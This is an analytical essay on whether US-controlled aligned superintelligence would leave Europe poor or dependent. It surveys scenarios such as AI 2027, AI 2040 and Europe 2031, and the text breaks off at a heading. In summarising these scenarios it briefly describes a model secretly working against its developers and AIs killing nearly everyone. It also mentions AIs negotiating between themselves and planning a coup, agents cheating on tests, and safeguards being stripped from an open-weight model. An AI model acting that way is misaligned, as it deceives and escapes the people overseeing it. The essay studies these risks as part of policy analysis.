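# Would aligned AI built by the United States leave Europe a dependent underclass?

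## What the claim says and what it assumes

Superintelligence usually means AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built it. Most writing about its dangers is about its makers losing control of it. A smaller and more recent group of writers assume instead that American developers build it first and that it does what they want, and ask what would then happen to people elsewhere. Some of them expect people in allied countries, above all Europeans, to become poor relative to Americans and dependent on American decisions, with no recourse. Others expect the same people to be rich and free, or at least hard to exclude.

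Most of the countries at issue are middle powers, meaning states with advanced economies and real influence but no developer of frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) that can match the American or Chinese leaders. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea are typical examples. Broadband Breakfast's *Europe's 'Middle Powers' Face Structural Challenges in AI Race* (2026), a report on a panel at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, uses the term in much the same way.

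### Why alignment does not settle who gains

Aligned AI is AI that reliably pursues the goals its controllers give it. This definition does not specify who the controllers are or whom they serve. They might be company executives, who answer to shareholders, or government officials, who answer to American voters. Europeans can buy shares in the company if it sells them, but they cannot vote in American elections.

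It makes some difference which of these groups is in charge. A company has a commercial reason to serve foreigners, since a bigger market brings more customers and higher prices, as the research organisation Forethought points out in a newsletter post. That reason would probably weigh less in a single national project, in which a government merges its country's AI efforts or directs them. Officials can put citizens first as a matter of policy, and they can do this by directing companies, without nationalising them.

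The policy writer Anton Leicht goes further in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*. He suggests that countries that build no frontier AI face more disruption when the technology serves Americans well than when it disappoints them. He reasons that if AI throws Americans out of work, their government can tax the developers, slow automation by law or redistribute the proceeds, and American voters can punish it for doing nothing. Workers who lose one job can look for another inside a large economy with few internal barriers to trade or movement. Both the voters and the tax base that grows with AI revenue are American, and all of these protections stop at the US border.

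In the LessWrong post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a contributor who is neither American nor Chinese asked what life would be like for a non-citizen if AI were aligned with the national interest of either country. (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, USG is the US government, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a human can.) Several people replied that the United States has a free press, independent courts and elections that can change its direction every four years. Others cited motives, saying that the heads of American AI companies have published generous plans for the world and that Americans created Wikipedia and give it away.

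These are opinions in a comment thread, but they show how the reassurance works. Elections and courts help foreigners indirectly, by making the American government more likely to behave decently, but they do not make it answerable to foreigners. The generous plans may be sincere, and sincerity may be enough, but foreigners cannot enforce them.

### From workers to countries

Americans used the word "underclass" before the debate about AI. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* cites a 1989 essay by Isabel Sawhill, who listed crime, drug abuse, teenage pregnancy, illiteracy and joblessness among its hallmarks. The newer phrase, "permanent underclass", comes from AI workers and startup founders around San Francisco, who used it about workers within one country. The journalist Jasmine Sun brought it to a wide audience in a *New York Times* essay on April 30, 2026. New Savanna's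 *The coming AI-driven workplace apocalypse* (2026), a blog post from the same day, reproduces her opening, where she says that most people she knows in the industry think the median person is "screwed".

Sun explained the idea in an interview with Rory Truex, *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*. Once machines do every job better and more cheaply than people, workers can no longer earn a living from their labour. People who already own capital hire machines instead and grow richer, while everyone else stays where they were when the change came, living on welfare or menial physical work. She called the phrase in many ways a meme and a hyperbole, but said young people cite it to explain why they must take a particular job now. In *notes on AI, labor, and China*, she acknowledges that most economists and AI experts do not expect the extreme version, and calls an underclass "a policy choice".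 City Journal's writer agrees that no such class is coming, arguing that human wants are unlimited and displaced labour will find new uses, but worries that hasty welfare schemes would create one.

Sun's remark about policy applies differently outside the United States. Americans who stand to lose can vote for the government that makes the choice. A Portuguese clerk who loses work to an American model can vote too, but her government may control neither the model nor the profits.

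Leicht explicitly asked whether whole countries, and not only groups within them, could fall permanently behind. He prefers the term "permanent periphery" because the countries he has in mind would still be productive. *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario with policy advice by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, warns that Europe will "lose the ability to shape its own future" unless it changes course. One version attributes the phrase "permanent underclass" to Silicon Valley "doomsayers" who think the fate of Europeans cannot be changed, and rejects their view. The Forethought post, whose author lives in Britain, describes how middle powers could become "supplicants" of the United States and proposes ways to prevent it.

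Frederike Kaltheuner, in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, objects that the Europe 2031 scenario depends on a chain of uncertain assumptions. Max von Thun, in *What Europe 2031 gets wrong*, argues that it overlooks Europe's power over access to its market. *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that AI development is a race with a finish line and predicts that several powerful AI operators will coexist. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* accepts that no coalition of middle powers can match American spending, but argues that they could keep a choice of supplier by concentrating on critical and regulated uses, where control matters more than cost.

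Europe is the usual example for several reasons. It is rich, so its relative position could fall a long way. It relies on American protection and technology, and it has no frontier AI developer. But it also makes things the United States needs, such as the Dutch firm ASML's machines for printing advanced chips.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* counts Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and others as part of Europe. The argument mostly concerns the European Union, its member states and the United Kingdom. The Union controls trade policy and enforces competition law. Member states control armies and most taxes, and often disagree with one another. Britain has left the Union and no longer shares its powers, but it has nuclear weapons. As a reader of the Forethought post observes, Google DeepMind is also still registered in Britain, although its owner is American.

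### Three meanings of "underclass"

People who argue about a European underclass often mean different things by it. Some mean absolute poverty, in which Europeans become worse off than they were before. Others mean relative poverty, in which Europeans fall far behind Americans but may still become better off than their parents. Still others mean dependence, in which another party can withdraw what Europeans need and they have no effective response.

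A hypothetical example shows how the meanings differ. A country starts out as rich per head as the United States, and incomes in both grow by 3 percent a year for 25 years, roughly doubling. Meanwhile, the country's hospitals, tax office and electricity grid come to rely on an American model run in American data centres, and no available alternative can do the job. The American president then asks for a change in the country's privacy law and mentions that its licence is under review. Parliament changes the law. Nobody in the country is poor by any measure, but it is dependent in the full sense. If American incomes had instead grown by 10 percent a year, they would have risen almost elevenfold, and the country's people would have about a fifth of what Americans have, without having lost anything they once owned.

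The pessimists make different predictions about living standards. Leicht expects societies on the periphery to move toward abundance, leisure and better health, but more slowly than the leaders. The Forethought post allows that citizens of middle powers could be very rich while their countries matter little economically. Juijn and colleagues are gloomier and foresee Europe becoming unable to fund its welfare systems, which would leave anyone who relies on them worse off than they are now.

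Relative poverty can also produce dependence. Leicht imagines Japan and Italy selling machines and Milanese suits for a shrinking share of a growing world economy, until they lack the industrial and military power to resist pressure. People in such a country could still live comfortably, but it would have very little influence.

### Five premises

The claim in its full form needs five things to be true.

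1. The United States leads, and American developers build superintelligence first.
2. The lead grows until it is decisive.
3. The AI stays under human control.
4. Americans withhold from allies either access to the AI or a share of the income from it.
5. Allies have no recourse.

Simple arithmetic gives Kaltheuner's objection some support. If each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole chain has about a 33 percent chance. That makes the full claim doubtful, but it doesn't justify ignoring it, since a one-in-three chance of such an outcome would worry most governments. Kaltheuner herself says a government could err by dismissing a real danger or by committing to a scenario that never arrives. Some harm could also occur if one of the premises is false. For example, allies might come to depend on the United States even if its lead never became decisive.

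Most of these writers take American leadership for granted. The Forethought post says that American companies will likely develop superintelligence, in American data centres and under American jurisdiction. But it also says it is "genuinely unclear" which country will get there first, and its advice to allies depends on that uncertainty. As long as China might win, the United States needs allies that make chips and chipmaking equipment. If the American lead were more secure, those allies would have less bargaining power.

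A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could overpower all rivals combined. The Forethought post describes an economic equivalent, in which America produces 99 percent of world output. Leicht gives reasons why a lead might reinforce itself: capable models help to build better ones, and revenue pays for more compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI. He adds that in cyberdefence or financial trading a model has to beat whatever the opponent is using, so no fixed level of capability is enough. The Effective Altruism Forum post rejects the premise outright. If several operators stay near the frontier, an ally that one of them refuses can turn to another, and a middle position for Europe looks much more feasible.

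The claim assumes that humans keep control of the AI, unlike the familiar worry that AI will escape its makers. If it did escape, Americans would share everyone else's fate and there would be little left to distribute. Humans can control an AI without it obeying every order. The Forethought post proposes that the United States build a superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Such a system could still be aligned, as long as its makers had chosen that limit.

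Withholding could happen in two ways. The more obvious is to deny access, which here means permission and capacity to use a frontier model, as opposed to ownership or control of it. Leicht sees three pressures to deny access: fear that rivals will copy a model by training on its answers, fear of misuse, and a shortage of computing capacity. Daan Juijn made the shortage argument in a June 2026 interview for Science Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. He said European AI law rests on the assumption that American providers will not want to lose European customers, but providers have little incentive to keep serving those customers when compute is scarce.

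The other way is for the United States to leave access open but keep the money, through profits and taxes. The Forethought post makes a serious counterargument. An AI model creates economic value only in combination with factories, physical labour, expert knowledge, supplier relationships and trusted brands, and most of these are outside the United States. Makers of general-purpose technologies have often captured only a small part of the gains, and competing AI companies may push one another's prices down. If this pattern holds, much of the income will go abroad even if nobody chooses to share it. But the post presents this as a hope, and the pattern comes from technologies that still needed people to operate them.

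Recourse means anything an ally can do that would hurt the United States enough to change its mind. Von Thun points to competition law and to the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, which lets the EU respond to foreign threats by restricting access to its market. The Forethought post suggests that allies could threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead, though its author admits this is far outside current political debate. These threats work only while the United States still needs what the allies can withhold. If the American government expects to need it less each year, it has a reason to wait. An ally that extracts a promise early also has to consider what will make the Americans keep it later.

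## How scenarios of American success treat everyone else

Very few people have described, month by month, a world in which American developers build superintelligence and it obeys them. The best-known attempt is one of the two endings of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is slightly ahead of DeepCent, a fictional Chinese rival. In September 2027 OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. In October a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it.

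In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and by 2030 the AI has killed nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop and reassess. The engineers rebuild the system so that they can read its reasoning, and in April 2028 they have a superintelligence that does what they want. Most of the assumptions behind the claim about a European underclass therefore hold in the slowdown ending: the United States leads, its lead grows and humans stay in control. Only scattered sentences mention people outside the United States and China, but together they give a fairly clear account of what happens to those people.

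### Allies in the slowdown ending

OpenBrain starts leaving allies out before the scenario splits into its two endings. In May 2027 it uses its best model only inside the company. It has promised to show its models to AISI, a British government institute that tests AI, before deploying them. But it counts only release to outside customers as deployment, so the British government doesn't know about the model. The European Union is just as far behind, because OpenBrain has not released its best models there. The company's contract with the Defense Department also requires security clearances, and OpenBrain fires or sidelines some of its non-American staff.

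In August the White House wants goodwill in case of a conflict with China. It gives its partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, useful information and limited access to some isolated copies of a model called Agent-3. No EU country belongs to that alliance. A month later OpenBrain has Agent-4. When a whistleblower reveals this in October, the allies realise that Washington has placated them with "glimpses of obsolete models". European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and hold summits to demand a pause, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China.

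The summits seem to achieve nothing. They take place before the committee votes, so they happen in both endings. The committee ignores them in one ending, and when it slows down in the other, Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the decision to public pressure and the members' own fear of the AI.

OpenBrain loses its lead because of the slowdown. In response, the president uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, in November to shut down the advanced AI projects of the next five American companies. He sells most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent. American companies together have about 70 percent and China about 10, which leaves roughly 20 percent for all other countries. The merged project answers to an enlarged committee of five to ten technology executives and five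 to ten government officials, including the president, and AI 2027 mentions no seat for an ally.

By February 2028 the American model speeds up AI research by a factor of 200. Some European leaders now call for an independent effort, but Europe's AI capabilities "continue to be insufficient". A European project would start with part of that remaining fifth of the world's compute, against a competitor that does several months of research in a day.

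In March the committee discusses whom the AI should serve. Its members wonder whether they could rewrite OpenBrain's specification, which sets out the goals and rules its models should follow, to balance everyone's interests equally. Then they ask who "everyone" is: "All humans, or just Americans?" They also consider a compromise that gives each committee member's opinion equal weight. They mostly put off the question because they have more urgent things to do. This may be the most important moment in the story for Europeans, because a committee they did not elect can decide whether their interests count at all.

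In July 2028, the American and Chinese AIs negotiate with each other. The American one, Safer-4, predicts that it will one day help its makers fill the universe with "utopian colony worlds populated by Americans and their allies". The two AIs agree that Safer-4 will get property rights to most of the resources in space and the Chinese AI will get the rest, and Safer-4 reports this to the White House. No allied government takes part, and the scenario does not specify which countries count as allies or how much they would receive. But Safer-4's prediction does include allies among the beneficiaries, which the committee had left undecided.

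In the scenario, fusion power, robots and cures for many diseases arrive in 2029. Poverty ends even in developing countries, through foreign aid and universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The scenario covers this in one sentence, without specifying whether a French citizen's basic income would come from Paris or Washington. This matters because almost all government revenue is expected to come from taxing or nationalising AI companies, which the scenario compares to an impoverished country sitting on giant oil fields. France has no comparable AI companies in the scenario. It might tax its own robot factories or American sales on its territory, or it might need transfers from abroad.

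Around 2030, protests in China grow into a bloodless coup that the AIs on both sides have been planning for years, and democratic elections follow. Similar events occur in other, unnamed countries. Remaining international disputes fade or end in America's favour, and countries join a highly federalised world government with United Nations branding and "obvious US control".

### Plenty without self-government

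An optimistic European could fairly read this scenario as a happy ending. Nobody is poor, many diseases have cures, and most people have a superintelligent adviser on their phone. According to a note in the scenario, the long-run outcome would be very positive for most people compared with what they expected in 2025, and the note does not limit this to Americans. This future has no underclass if the word means people who are worse off than before.

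In the scenario, anyone who held the right AI investments pulls far ahead of everyone else. One online commenter asked what an ordinary person should do if its premises were true. The suggestions included buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia and moving to the United States, on the grounds that the benefits of the scenario's "slowdown" ending would go mainly to American citizens. The scenario contains little to confirm this, and the end of poverty abroad counts against the strongest form of the claim. But the advice is sensible in one way, because shares and citizenship would give a person a claim on the gains, while foreign aid depends on someone else's decision to send it.

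The same ending looks much worse to someone who cares about self-government. Europeans live under a world government that another country controls, and the scenario describes no election in which they could change that. "Highly federalised" might mean that member states keep their own schools, courts and police, so Europeans could still govern much of daily life. But they would have no effective response on anything Washington cared about, so they would be fully dependent even though they were rich.

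People who have everything they need might not mind very much, and many would probably accept the bargain, but they could not enforce it. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the committee eventually hands its power back to Congress and the public or keeps it. They think wider control would help foreigners because a larger group is more likely to include people who care about them, but foreigners would still depend on that concern.

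AI 2027 does not recommend any of this. Its race ending was written first and describes what seemed most plausible. Its slowdown ending came from asking how humans might most likely have stayed in control from the same starting point. AI 2027 does not endorse many of the choices in the slowdown ending and treats its assumptions about alignment as optimistic, so it would be unfair to read that ending as a blueprint for American supremacy. It does remark, though, that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like it.

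### Alliances on paper

Americans had earlier proposed more generous arrangements for allies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote the most influential of these proposals, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted that the US government would take charge of AI once officials understood how close superintelligence was. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions on chips and power, and democracies to form a coalition.

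In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted close allies to help the United States build superintelligence. Britain would contribute DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would contribute their part of the chip supply chain, and other democracies would contribute their industry. His model was the Quebec Agreement, the wartime pact between the United States and Britain on the atomic bomb. He also proposed offering a wider group of countries, including some non-democracies, a share in the peaceful benefits and a promise not to attack them with superintelligence. In return, they would give up building their own and accept limits on dangerous uses. He expected national security uses to come first and most civilian uses later.

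Outsiders do better here than in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, because they receive benefits under an agreement rather than as a gift. In exchange, they stop developing their own superintelligence, which leaves them with less to fall back on if the Americans later change the terms.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed something similar, which he called an "entente", in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, deny them to adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. It would then offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support, until even its opponents were better off joining. European democracies would presumably belong from the start, and so would help decide what other countries received. But Amodei sketched the idea in a few paragraphs, without rules for how members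 would vote or divide the income.

*Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, rejects two assumptions behind such plans: that states will inevitably turn superintelligence into a weapon, and that the country that builds it must become an untouchable hegemon. It argues for sharing the benefits of superintelligence and even some of the power over it. If the paper is right, outsiders could bargain over their share for longer than Aschenbrenner's account suggests.

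Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes voting rules. The founding members would be the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are essential to the chip supply chain. Members would invest, earn returns on their shares and ban all frontier training outside the project. Non-members in good standing would also receive shares, while countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

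The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, so it could make most decisions alone, since these need only a simple majority. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, so any four founders could block one. Only Britain, Germany and the Netherlands are European founders; France is not a founder. Unless the three European founders held more than a third of all votes, they would need another founder, such as Canada or South Korea, to help them block a major decision.

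This is still a much stronger position than Europeans have in *AI 2027*. Shareholders receive income without having to ask for it, and a minority with a veto can block some rule changes. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* also says such a project is more likely than a purely American one to produce a formal agreement on sharing benefits. That seems plausible, since foreign investors would want their terms in writing before they paid. It is less clear whether the United States would keep to those terms once it no longer needed its partners.

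So far nobody has built any of these alliances. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) checked Aschenbrenner's essay against events up to May 21, 2026. He found that the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition, and American export controls had loosened. Some of Aschenbrenner's dates had not yet arrived, so a coalition could still form, but Europeans cannot count on membership in one that does not yet exist.

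### Spreading AI under a deal with China

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2040* in 2026, and its announcement describes the main path, Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In Plan A, the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two governments forbid AI systems from rapidly improving themselves through automated research and make frontier developers publish how they train their models. Because the leaders have slowed down and their methods are public, companies in other countries can catch up. By the mid-2030s, several companies in several countries have AI as good as the best human experts, and competition keeps any of them from dictating terms. The agreement later expands to include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each country regulates its own companies and can inspect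 the other countries.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Europeans receive aid and use products that Americans control, whereas under Plan A, European companies could own competitive models and European governments could tax those companies. That matters greatly in a world where, by 2036 or 2037, only 8 percent of Americans still have paid work and most people live on a public dividend. If European jobs disappeared at the same rate, a government with its own AI industry could pay such a dividend without asking the United States for the money.

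However, the United States and China still make the main decisions. According to Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing Plan A*, the chip industry's companies and factories are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes", and Washington and Beijing tell them to sell only to licensed customers. These client states presumably include the Netherlands, home of ASML, whose machines are among Europe's strongest bargaining assets. Under Plan A, those machines would help enforce an agreement between the United States and China.

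Allies also provide territory. Under one proposal, China would build new data centres in Canada and the United States would build some in Mongolia, so that each side could destroy the other's without starting a world war if the deal collapsed. Canada might well agree, but its role would be to host Chinese data centres so that the United States could destroy them if necessary.

The commitment to openness is controversial on safety grounds. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that publishing research methods would help somebody discover how to build superintelligence on modest hardware. He wanted governments to restrict advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearance, and to station Chinese and American officials permanently in each other's laboratories. His rule might be safer, but it would remove the openness through which Plan A helps other countries.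 Two governments would be keeping the secret, but other countries would know roughly what they know in *AI 2027*.

Plan A also depends on the two governments staying in it. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan does not explain why either should keep accepting the deal as political leaders, technology and relative power change. The plan calls for inspections covering about 99 percent of the world's AI compute, but by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not yet exist. European companies would be especially vulnerable to a breakdown because they can catch up only while those ahead hold back. If the race resumed, they could fall behind again very quickly.

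### Five futures from a European think tank

In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) consider the question from Europe's perspective, through five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. The scenarios are meant to help officials choose policies without knowing what kind of future they will face. They differ in how fast AI improves and how many organisations develop the most advanced systems, and each has two endings.

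Europe does best in "The Plateau", the scenario where AI disappoints. Developers run out of good training data, their AI agents learn to cheat on tests instead of mastering tasks, and investors lose patience. Europe increases its spending while American investment stalls, and a company in one EU country almost matches the American and Chinese leaders. By 2027, small, cheap models run on phones and laptops.

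In the "bright winter" ending of this scenario, nobody decides how the benefits are distributed. People have useful AI because it is cheap and because some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters are public, so anyone with enough compute can run them. A European hospital with a copy of such a model can keep using it even if the US government objects, which makes its access much more secure than a subscription.

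Europe's access to open-weight models may not last. In the other ending, "decentralised mayhem", an American company releases a powerful open-weight model, and a group of researchers removes its safeguards. Criminals use the altered versions to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments. The United States, the European Union and China then ban the publication of large models, so Europeans lose their most independent source of AI. Small businesses have to buy protection from companies that keep their models closed.

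So far, the evidence is against AI progress plateauing on the predicted timetable. Dubach found that by May 2026 most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts in Aschenbrenner's essay had come true, gained support or stayed on course. This is hard to reconcile with an industry running out of data and money. AI could still hit a limit later, but a European government would be taking a considerable risk if it relied on that happening in time for it to catch up.

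"Big AI" is more relevant to this question. In this scenario, AI agents become very capable but still need human supervision, and progress depends on compute. The United States controls the critical parts of the chip supply chain, so American companies get the best hardware. Europe stalls because its members disagree, and restrictions on open-weight models remove the cheap alternative. A few American companies end up setting the terms for the world's AI economy.

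In this scenario, companies decide how AI is distributed, and outsiders get it by paying for it. In one ending, digital workers bring growth but leave human labour behind, and in the other, a few firms control AI so completely that no government can challenge them. In both, ordinary market power is enough to make Europe dependent, even without superintelligence, a decisive American lead or a hostile president. *The future of AI*, the online edition of the Centre for Future Generations' study, lists among its main lessons that control over AI supply chains may concentrate power and threaten the sovereignty of others, particularly the EU.

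The remaining scenarios cover geopolitical competition and a rapid takeoff in which AI improves itself. The full set separates two things that *AI 2027* combines, the speed of progress and the number of organisations in control. Slow progress with very few suppliers could leave Europe dependent, while fast progress with many competing suppliers might not. A European government can do very little about how fast AI improves, but it has more influence over how many suppliers it can choose from.

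### What a scenario is evidence of

Scenarios like these can show that a story is coherent. In the slowdown ending, a commercial race leads to American world government without anybody intending to harm an ally. OpenBrain interprets a promise narrowly, the White House guards its secrets, and a busy committee postpones an awkward question. Europe's exclusion would therefore probably not require American malice.

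Writing out a scenario step by step also exposes questions that a general claim, such as "aligned AI would benefit humanity", can hide. Anyone describing March 2028 has to decide whose interests go into the specification and who gets to choose. Kokotajlo and colleagues deserve credit for raising that question, even though their characters avoid it.

The support for the claims in AI 2027 varies a great deal in quality. Its forecasts of compute and AI capability come with published research whose assumptions readers can check, but the end of poverty in developing countries has no comparable calculation behind it. AI 2027 acknowledges that even the technical part is very uncertain. The step from AI that does most of a research engineer's job to AI that beats every human at every task could take up to five times as long as the scenario describes, or as little as a fifth of the time. AI 2027 also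 compares predicting what such an AI would do to predicting the moves of a far better chess player.

Dubach's results also suggest caution, because Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts did much better than his political proposals, and how Americans treat foreigners is a political matter. Being right about data centres does not make an author's account of foreign aid trustworthy. However, this comparison covers only one essay, and a proposal that nobody adopts is not a failed prediction.

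Agreement between the scenarios is also weaker evidence than it seems, because when several of them show Europe falling behind, they may be repeating a shared assumption. Kokotajlo worked on both *AI 2027* and Plan A. Juijn co-wrote the Brussels scenarios and later *Europe 2031*. The Centre for Future Generations says in its methodology that it gathered informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*.

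None of these scenarios can show how likely it is. *Plan A* puts the chance of something like it at 5 to 20 percent, but that is a judgement about the world and not a result of the story. Each added event makes the whole story less likely, which was Kaltheuner's objection to *Europe 2031*. The treatment of foreigners is also easy to change. If the slowdown ending gave aid only to countries that bought American weapons, the rest of the plot would work just as well.

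## Europe 2031: a scenario of decline by dependence

On June 11, 2026, Juijn and colleagues published *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe, which *AI 2027* had mentioned only in passing. It follows two fictional characters: Caroline Dubois, a French trade official at the European Commission, and Christian Vogt, a German who runs an AI company in San Francisco. Over five years, Europeans come to rely on American AI for more and more of their economy, but they gain no leverage to deter Americans from withholding it. In March 2031, the White House threatens to cut off their access.

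A group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors wrote Europe 2031. On its *About* page (2026), they say they do not mean the story as a prediction. They want readers to accept that this kind of future is plausible, and they attach little weight to exact dates. They also thank the AI Futures Project for inspiration and Anton Leicht for advice that heavily shaped the storyline. Agreement between this scenario and Leicht's essay about Europe's prospects is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions would be.

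### Where the record ends

The first part of the story, from January 2025 to June 2026, describes real events and companies. Only the private lives of Caroline and Christian are fictional. Speculation starts in August 2026, and from then on the leading companies are invented. Atlas leads in the United States, Helios in Europe and Zimo in China.

The scenario starts from a factual account of Europe's position in June 2026. According to Juijn and colleagues, Europe hosted about 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the time, and the United States about 80 percent. The largest American AI supercomputer ran at 1,250 megawatts and the largest European one at 83. The EU hoped to attract €200 billion of private money for AI data centres by 2036, about a quarter of what the big American cloud companies were spending in 2026 alone. The US government had also begun to influence which foreigners got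 the newest models, first with Anthropic's Mythos and then through an executive order.

Several readers quoted in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026) think the scenario's facts were chosen to suit a gloomy story. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI risk, said the scenario leaves out successes such as the EU's code of practice for large AI models. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe called it unfair to portray Commission officials as out of touch with AI. Verdi may be right about the officials, but neither objection changes the compute figures.

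### Buying European, 2026 to 2028

In the scenario, the German chancellor visits San Francisco in August 2026 and comes home convinced that Europe has misjudged AI. His technical advisers want to free data-centre builders from almost all regulation, but his political advisers warn that voters would not forgive it, and they win. At a summit in Strasbourg in September, he and the French president promise a European frontier AI. A public research institute gets €2 billion, and the Commission proposes a Digital Sovereignty Regulation, which would require critical public services to run entirely on European cloud and AI software by 2032.

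This guarantees European developers customers but does not improve their models. In the summer of 2027 Zimo publishes the weights of a model that is as good at hacking as Mythos, and criminals use it to lock hospitals, universities and regional governments out of their own systems. The agencies that switched early to European suppliers suffer most, because Atlas is far ahead of Helios in cyberdefence. Agencies that kept an American contract do better, although they get the best American models two to six months late.

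The attacks ease only when the United States and China each restrict the publication of frontier models. Caroline's colleagues are relieved, but few notice that Europe has lost the only frontier models it could run without permission.

By January 2028 Helios is still about 18 months behind the American leaders, and some politicians count that as a success. But models now improve much faster, so a gap that was roughly one generation of models in 2023 is many generations by 2028. A software engineer at a French bank tells Caroline that he isn't allowed to upload anything substantive to Atlas, and that Helios, which he is allowed to use, is worse. So he runs Atlas on his own laptop and copies the files across.

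In May 2028 Washington wants the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling and servicing its older machines in China. It threatens to use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American law to goods that foreigners make with American technology. Other EU governments can't agree on a response. Japan and South Korea, which depend on American military protection, decline to help. The Dutch give in, and Europe gets nothing in return for a concession that the United States badly wanted.

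### Why American growth pulls ahead

By August 2028 the American economy is growing by 3.8 percent a year and the European economy by 1.6 percent. Europeans can still use mostly the same models as Americans, so lack of access cannot explain the gap. Juijn and colleagues give three other reasons.

1. Americans own the companies and data centres whose revenue is growing fastest. Promising European startups take American money and often move overseas.
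2. European firms use AI less. A law firm in Milan forbids its lawyers to use frontier models, and loses work to an American firm whose AI handles Italian, French and German law at once.
3. European firms reorganise slowly. Works councils, the bodies that represent employees inside a company, delay changes, and employment law makes it hard to dismiss people whose work AI now does.

The slow reorganisation has a pleasant side. A former classmate of Caroline's works three hours a day, leaves the rest to her AI agents and has taken up gardening. But her employer pays for both her and the agents, while its American rivals pay only for the agents.

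These growth rates would not by themselves make Europeans an underclass. If they lasted for ten years, the United States would gain about 24 percent on Europe, but Europeans would still be about 17 percent richer than at the start. That relative loss is real but modest compared with the damage later in the story. Two of the three causes are European habits that European governments could change without US approval. Europe 2031 has a separate forecast for its compute figures, but the story contains no calculation behind its growth rates.

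The damage spreads through government budgets. European governments tax wages earned in Europe. As firms replace workers with American AI, more of the money they spent on wages goes to American companies and investors, often through low-tax countries where European governments cannot tax it. Unemployment claims also rise, and the AI boom pushes up interest rates around the world, which hurts indebted countries such as France.

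### The licensing rule of 2029

In April 2029 compute is so scarce that AI companies are rationing their best models and raising prices. The American government introduces the Frontier Inference Services Rule, which limits how much inference (the running of trained models for users) American providers may sell abroad. It sorts countries into tiers:

| Tier | Countries named | Access |
|---|---|---|
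| 1 | The Five Eyes, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands | Unrestricted commercial use |
| 2 | About 100 countries, including most of Europe | Together, at most 25 percent of any provider's frontier inference |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran and other hostile states | None by default |

European customers already account for nearly a quarter of American frontier inference, and now they must share the 25 percent cap with about eighty other countries. Juijn and colleagues estimate that a fair division would roughly halve what Europeans get. If a provider sells 24 of every 100 units to Europeans and the other countries in the tier want another 24, it has to fit 48 units of demand under a cap of 25. The halving depends on heavy demand from those other countries, and Europe could keep nearly all it had if they wanted little.

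Within a week, European businesses without long-term contracts receive notices of smaller volumes and higher prices. They cannot switch to another American company, because the same rule binds every American provider. Atlas and its competitors privately ask the White House to relent but don't press hard, because losing European customers barely affects their income. They can sell the freed capacity to Americans or use it for their own research.

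The Commission then considers using the Anti-Coercion Instrument. After four months it finds that the rule is coercion, but that most of its possible responses would hurt Europeans. Tariffs on American digital services would make AI even more expensive. A ban on American suppliers in public procurement would add little, since the Digital Sovereignty Regulation is already removing them. The Commission proposes suspending American AI companies' intellectual property rights and blocking American takeovers. It also considers restricting ASML's sales and servicing to chip factories in Arizona. Of all the options, this would hurt the United States most, and it might provoke retaliation that Europe could not bear.

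The vote falls short of the qualified majority that the measures need. The Netherlands, Ireland, Poland and the Baltic states oppose them, and Italy abstains. This part of the plot is a little unconvincing. A qualified majority normally takes 15 of the 27 member states with 65 percent of the EU's population, and the countries named here have only about 28 percent. Spain or several smaller states would also have had to oppose the measures or abstain. That could easily happen, but it would take more disunity than the story describes.

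### Debt, takeovers and an ultimatum

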